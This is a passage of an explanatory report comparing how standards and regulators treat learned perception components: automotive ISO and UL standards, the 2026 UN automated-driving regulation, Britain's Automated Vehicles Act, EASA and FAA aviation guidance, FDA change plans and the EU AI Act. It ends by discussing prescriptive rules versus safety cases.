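ISO 21448, from 2022, covers functional insufficiencies. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. Once the engineers of the campus shuttle find that their detector misses people in low sun, low sun is a known unsafe scenario. They can add a sensor or stop running the shuttle when the sun is low. Engineers also have to search for unsafe scenarios they don't yet know about, until the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. The standard requires such criteria but does not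 supply the numbers, so the engineers themselves would have to defend the shuttle's limit of 3 failures in 100,000 encounters.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in vehicles. It covers the AI component's safety requirements, datasets, testing, measures during operation and the assurance argument, much as AMLAS does. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and must review after three years.

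UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition was published in 2023, covers safety cases for automated vehicles and similar products. It lists topics that the case must address, including the training data and the robustness of learned functions to variation in their inputs, but sets no pass mark for safety. It also requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to check whether a claim still holds in service. For the shuttle, one indicator could be how often the lidar stops the vehicle for a person the camera missed.

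### The UN regulation on automated driving

A UN vehicle forum approved global regulations for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first of their kind.

The forum adopted two texts with largely the same technical content. They differ in legal force, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and these countries recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group, including the United States and China, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law.

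Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The British government expects it to take effect in early 2027, while Connected Automated Driving expected it to do so about a month after the vote. The later date is more likely because the underlying treaty gives countries six months to object.

The manufacturer has to show that its driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It needs:

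- a safety management system, meaning documented processes for managing safety from development through to service
- a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, with reasons for trusting the test methods
- equipment that records safety-relevant data
- monitoring in service, with reports of significant safety events to the authorities.

Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the drafters chose a safety case over a single performance figure.

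Under these rules, the authority approves the vehicle's driving system and does not approve the perception component separately. The argument about the detector is one part of the manufacturer's safety case, so the authority needs people who can find a weak step in that argument. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements on authorities' competence also apply to countries that receive an approved vehicle. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. If that authority misses an error like SMIRK's two versions of one limit, the other countries may accept the vehicle without anyone else checking.

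The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving systems, and manufacturers there certify their own compliance with vehicle standards. In January 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments on a draft UN regulation meant to serve as a template. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of the template, and to notify the UN forum in writing if it finds it cannot.

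Since 2022, the EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published in its law database, EUR-Lex. They also require safety management, tests and reporting while vehicles are in service. In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, ERTICO welcomes the UN rules as a way to prevent separate national approaches.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

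Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but most of it is not due to take effect until late 2027. Before then, companies can apply to run vehicles without a safety driver under a pilot scheme. The Department for Transport's guidance for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" safety case, the same three adjectives AMLAS uses. Under the guidance, assessors should draw on the draft UN regulation, ISO 26262 and "ISO 21488", evidently a misprint for ISO 21448.

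Suppose the campus shuttle is to run on a British road. The operator needs an order exempting it from rules the shuttle cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. The operator also needs a permit to carry passengers. According to the guidance, a shuttle without a driver's seat or manual controls is unlikely to qualify under current vehicle-approval routes, so it might be rejected before anyone reads its safety case.

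The Vehicle Certification Agency and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency assess the driving system by auditing the company's processes, reviewing the evidence in the safety case, and running their own spot tests to confirm that evidence. The transport secretary makes the final decision.

The spot tests can expose a badly wrong claim but cannot confirm a very low failure rate. Over 100 independent encounters, a detector that fails in 1% of encounters has a 63% chance of failing at least once, but one that fails ten times as often as the shuttle's limit allows has only a 3% chance.

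Once the service is running, the company has to notify the authorities of certain events, such as collisions, within 24 hours. It also has to notify them before making certain hardware or software changes. The authorities specify these changes for each pilot, and retraining the detector is likely to be one of them.

Under the full Act, a vehicle will have to pass a "self-driving test" by showing that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The transport secretary will judge this against a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out ten draft principles in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

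Several of the principles apply directly to perception. Vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so a detector that often misses wheelchair users would be unacceptable even if its average performance were good. Vehicles should also recognise the limits within which they can drive, and respond safely to instructions from emergency services and other officials. Waymo's recalls show why this last requirement is needed.

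### Aviation

Standards for aircraft software prescribe the development process in detail. DO-178C, the main one, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Many concern tracing requirements to code and tests, which fails when the software is a trained network. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2020), Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues conclude that traditional design assurance works for only some parts of a system that contains a neural network.

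EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, asks for "learning assurance" for machine-learning components. The idea dates from a report by EASA's AI task force and the company Daedalean, which extended the usual V-shaped development process into a W shape. In the first V, engineers set requirements for the data and the model, train the model and verify it. In the second, they convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because conversion, for example to lower numerical precision, can change the outputs. A proof about the original model therefore may not hold for the converted one.

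EASA asks for evidence that the system performs its function safely within its declared operational domain. The evidence includes requirements, verification, robustness tests, monitoring and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. EASA also asks for controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and for checks that the data are representative.

The link to the safety assessment matters because the most dangerous type of error can change during a flight. Forsberg and colleagues give the example of a camera system that guides a landing. Far from the airport, false detections are the main danger, because the system could mistake a motorway for a runway. Close to the ground, the system must detect any object on the runway, even if it cannot identify it.

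EASA took the first formal step towards rules in November 2025 with proposal NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2), and that the consultation ran for three months. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also released for comment a draft of its next concept paper, which it says extends the guidance to Level 3, "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. A detector that lands an aircraft with no pilot on board would probably fall under Level 3, which the 2025 proposal does not cover.

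SAE International and EUROCAE, two aerospace standards bodies, set up committees on AI in 2019 and are jointly writing a matching industry standard, which will be numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to give developers a process for learned components that regulators can accept, but it was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. Until a regulator recognises a finished version, applicants have to agree on suitable evidence for each project.

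The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also takes this approach in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, which recommends starting with low-risk uses and relying on existing approval processes and industry standards where possible. The roadmap distinguishes a "learned" system, whose weights stay fixed after training, from a "learning" system, which keeps changing in service. It imposes no requirements on applicants.

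### General standards, medical devices and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) gives general guidance on AI in safety functions and sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, additional methods can make up for the gaps in the second, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. A large perception network could fall in the second or third class, depending on how much one trusts the additional methods. As a technical report, the document cannot contain requirements, so the same committee began work on a successor that can, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

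Medical regulators have gone furthest in dealing with retraining. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a change plan together with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their risks and benefits. For example, a manufacturer could retrain a tumour detector for a new scanner and release the new version without another application, provided it passes the tests in the plan. The FDA therefore approves the tests before the new network exists. This works only if the tests can catch a bad version and developers cannot tune the network to them.

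The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components of products, to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Their data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Their systems must be appropriately accurate and robust.

These duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU must take them into account when it writes rules under its vehicle and aviation laws. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* gives this requirement as a reason for the agency's rulemaking.

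The EU's 2024 AI Act set its requirements to apply from August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### What each regime demands

The table summarises the evidence that would concern a learned perception component. "As the case requires" means the manufacturer has to choose and justify the evidence.

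| Regime | Hazard-derived requirements | Data evidence | Robustness evidence | Test evidence | Monitoring | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Yes, with integrity levels | None for training data | None for networks | Software and vehicle tests | Field reports of faults | Yes, stricter at higher levels |
| ISO 21448 | Yes, with acceptance criteria | Guidance on machine learning | Performance under triggering conditions | Known scenarios and a search for unknown ones | Yes | Evaluation before release |
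| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, for the AI component | Requirements for datasets | A property to consider | Component and system tests | Yes | Evaluation of the argument |
| UL 4600 | Yes, in the safety case | Argument that data are adequate | Argument about input variation | As the case requires | Safety performance indicators | Yes |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Yes, for the driving system | As the case requires | As the case requires | Simulation, track and road | Yes, with reports to authorities | Approval authority |
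| British pilot scheme | Yes, for the driving system | As the case requires | As the case requires | Company's tests and official spot tests | Yes, with first reports in 24 hours | Two government agencies |
| EASA learning assurance | Yes, linked to the safety assessment | Collection, labels, representativeness | Robustness tests | Tests on separate data | Yes | EASA |
| FDA change plan | Risk assessment of each planned change | Data for retraining and testing | As the plan requires | Criteria fixed in advance | As the plan requires | FDA |
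| EU AI Act | Risk management | Relevant, representative, few errors | Resilience to errors and attacks | Tests against preset measures | Yes | Depends on the product law |

The regimes agree most on hazards, testing and monitoring, and least on data. The vehicle approval rules let the manufacturer decide how much to prove about its training images, so an assessor would have to ask whether they include construction workers, for example.

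### Where formal verification appears

None of these regimes requires a proof of local robustness. EASA comes closest in its 2024 concept paper, where it asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable throughout its operational design domain and robust in adverse conditions. Stability here means that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. Formal methods are one way to show stability, and EASA studied them with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in 2023. But proofs around individual images cover only tiny parts of the domain, so they could not satisfy EASA's request alone.

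ISO 26262's table of methods for checking software units recommends formal verification for integrity levels C and D and makes no recommendation for A and B. The table concerns program code, so a proof that the code running a network never divides by zero would fit it better than a proof about the network's output on a pedestrian image. In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, similarly accepts formal proofs in place of some tests of conventional software.

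ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 treat robustness as something to analyse or argue for, and none requires formal proof. The AI Act requires robustness and, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples, but does not mention formal verification. NHTSA and Inside Global Tech list what the UN rules require, and their lists include neither local robustness nor formal proof.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the most detailed text on the subject, sets out a methodology for assessing the robustness of neural networks with formal methods. A company can cite the standard to show that it carried out its proofs properly, but it would still have to explain why the input regions it chose matter for safety.

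### Prescriptive rules or safety cases

A prescriptive rule specifies what a product must do or which test it must pass. Its advantages are that outsiders can check compliance and different companies have to meet the same standard. China is taking a more prescriptive approach than the UN. Its representative said the Chinese regulation builds on the draft UN template but adds more detailed provisions.

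The simplest prescriptive rule would be a numerical limit on harm. A respondent to the British government's call for evidence suggested requiring automated vehicles to have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. *Automated vehicles* rejects a numerical target in the draft principles because small pilots produce too little data, the right benchmark varies between types of road, and collision figures arrive only after the decision to allow a vehicle on the road.

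The EU's 2022 rules suggest one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, though manufacturers may use other measures. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving 12 hours a day would need almost seven years to cover those hours. No manufacturer could verify the rate by driving before approval, but it is still useful as a target at the top of a fault tree.

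The British draft relies on observable behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Government agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for people into a set of competencies for vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar assessment. Its model of "careful and competent" would be a driver good enough to enter examiner training.

*Automated vehicles* assumes that if vehicles show these behaviours, the fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. That inference is weaker for a network than for a person. A driving test for people can be short because nearly everyone who takes it has years of practice at recognising other people. A network can recognise every pedestrian on a test drive and still miss a later one who is wearing unfamiliar clothes.

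With a safety case, a regulator does not have to foresee every failure. An official list of test scenarios written ten years ago would have included too few electric scooters. But the work of foreseeing failures then falls to the manufacturer, which has a stake in the result, and to an assessor with limited time. Industry has welcomed the UN approach. In the British consultation, industry respondents also objected to any standard above "careful and competent", arguing that nobody could measure it. The same objection applies to "careful and competent", because the consultation found no clear definition of it.

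For perception, the choice between a prescribed test and a safety case depends on whether anyone can write a complete rule for correct behavior. Traffic law already defines what a car must do when a school bus has its stop arm out, so a regulator can prescribe a test for it, and Waymo's record suggests that such a test would be worthwhile. Nobody can write an equally complete rule for which patterns of pixels show a person, so recognizing people needs a safety argument supported by statistics. The UN rules partly combine the two approaches, since they prescribe data recording and reporting but leave most performance evidence to the safety case.

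The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), regards the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology. Much of the practical detail is still undecided. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on what evidence manufacturers should supply. The drafters expected to refine it for a UN meeting in September. The working group on automated driving meets again in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda includes the safety-case provisions, functional insufficiencies, how to assess a "competent and careful" driver, and end-to-end systems.
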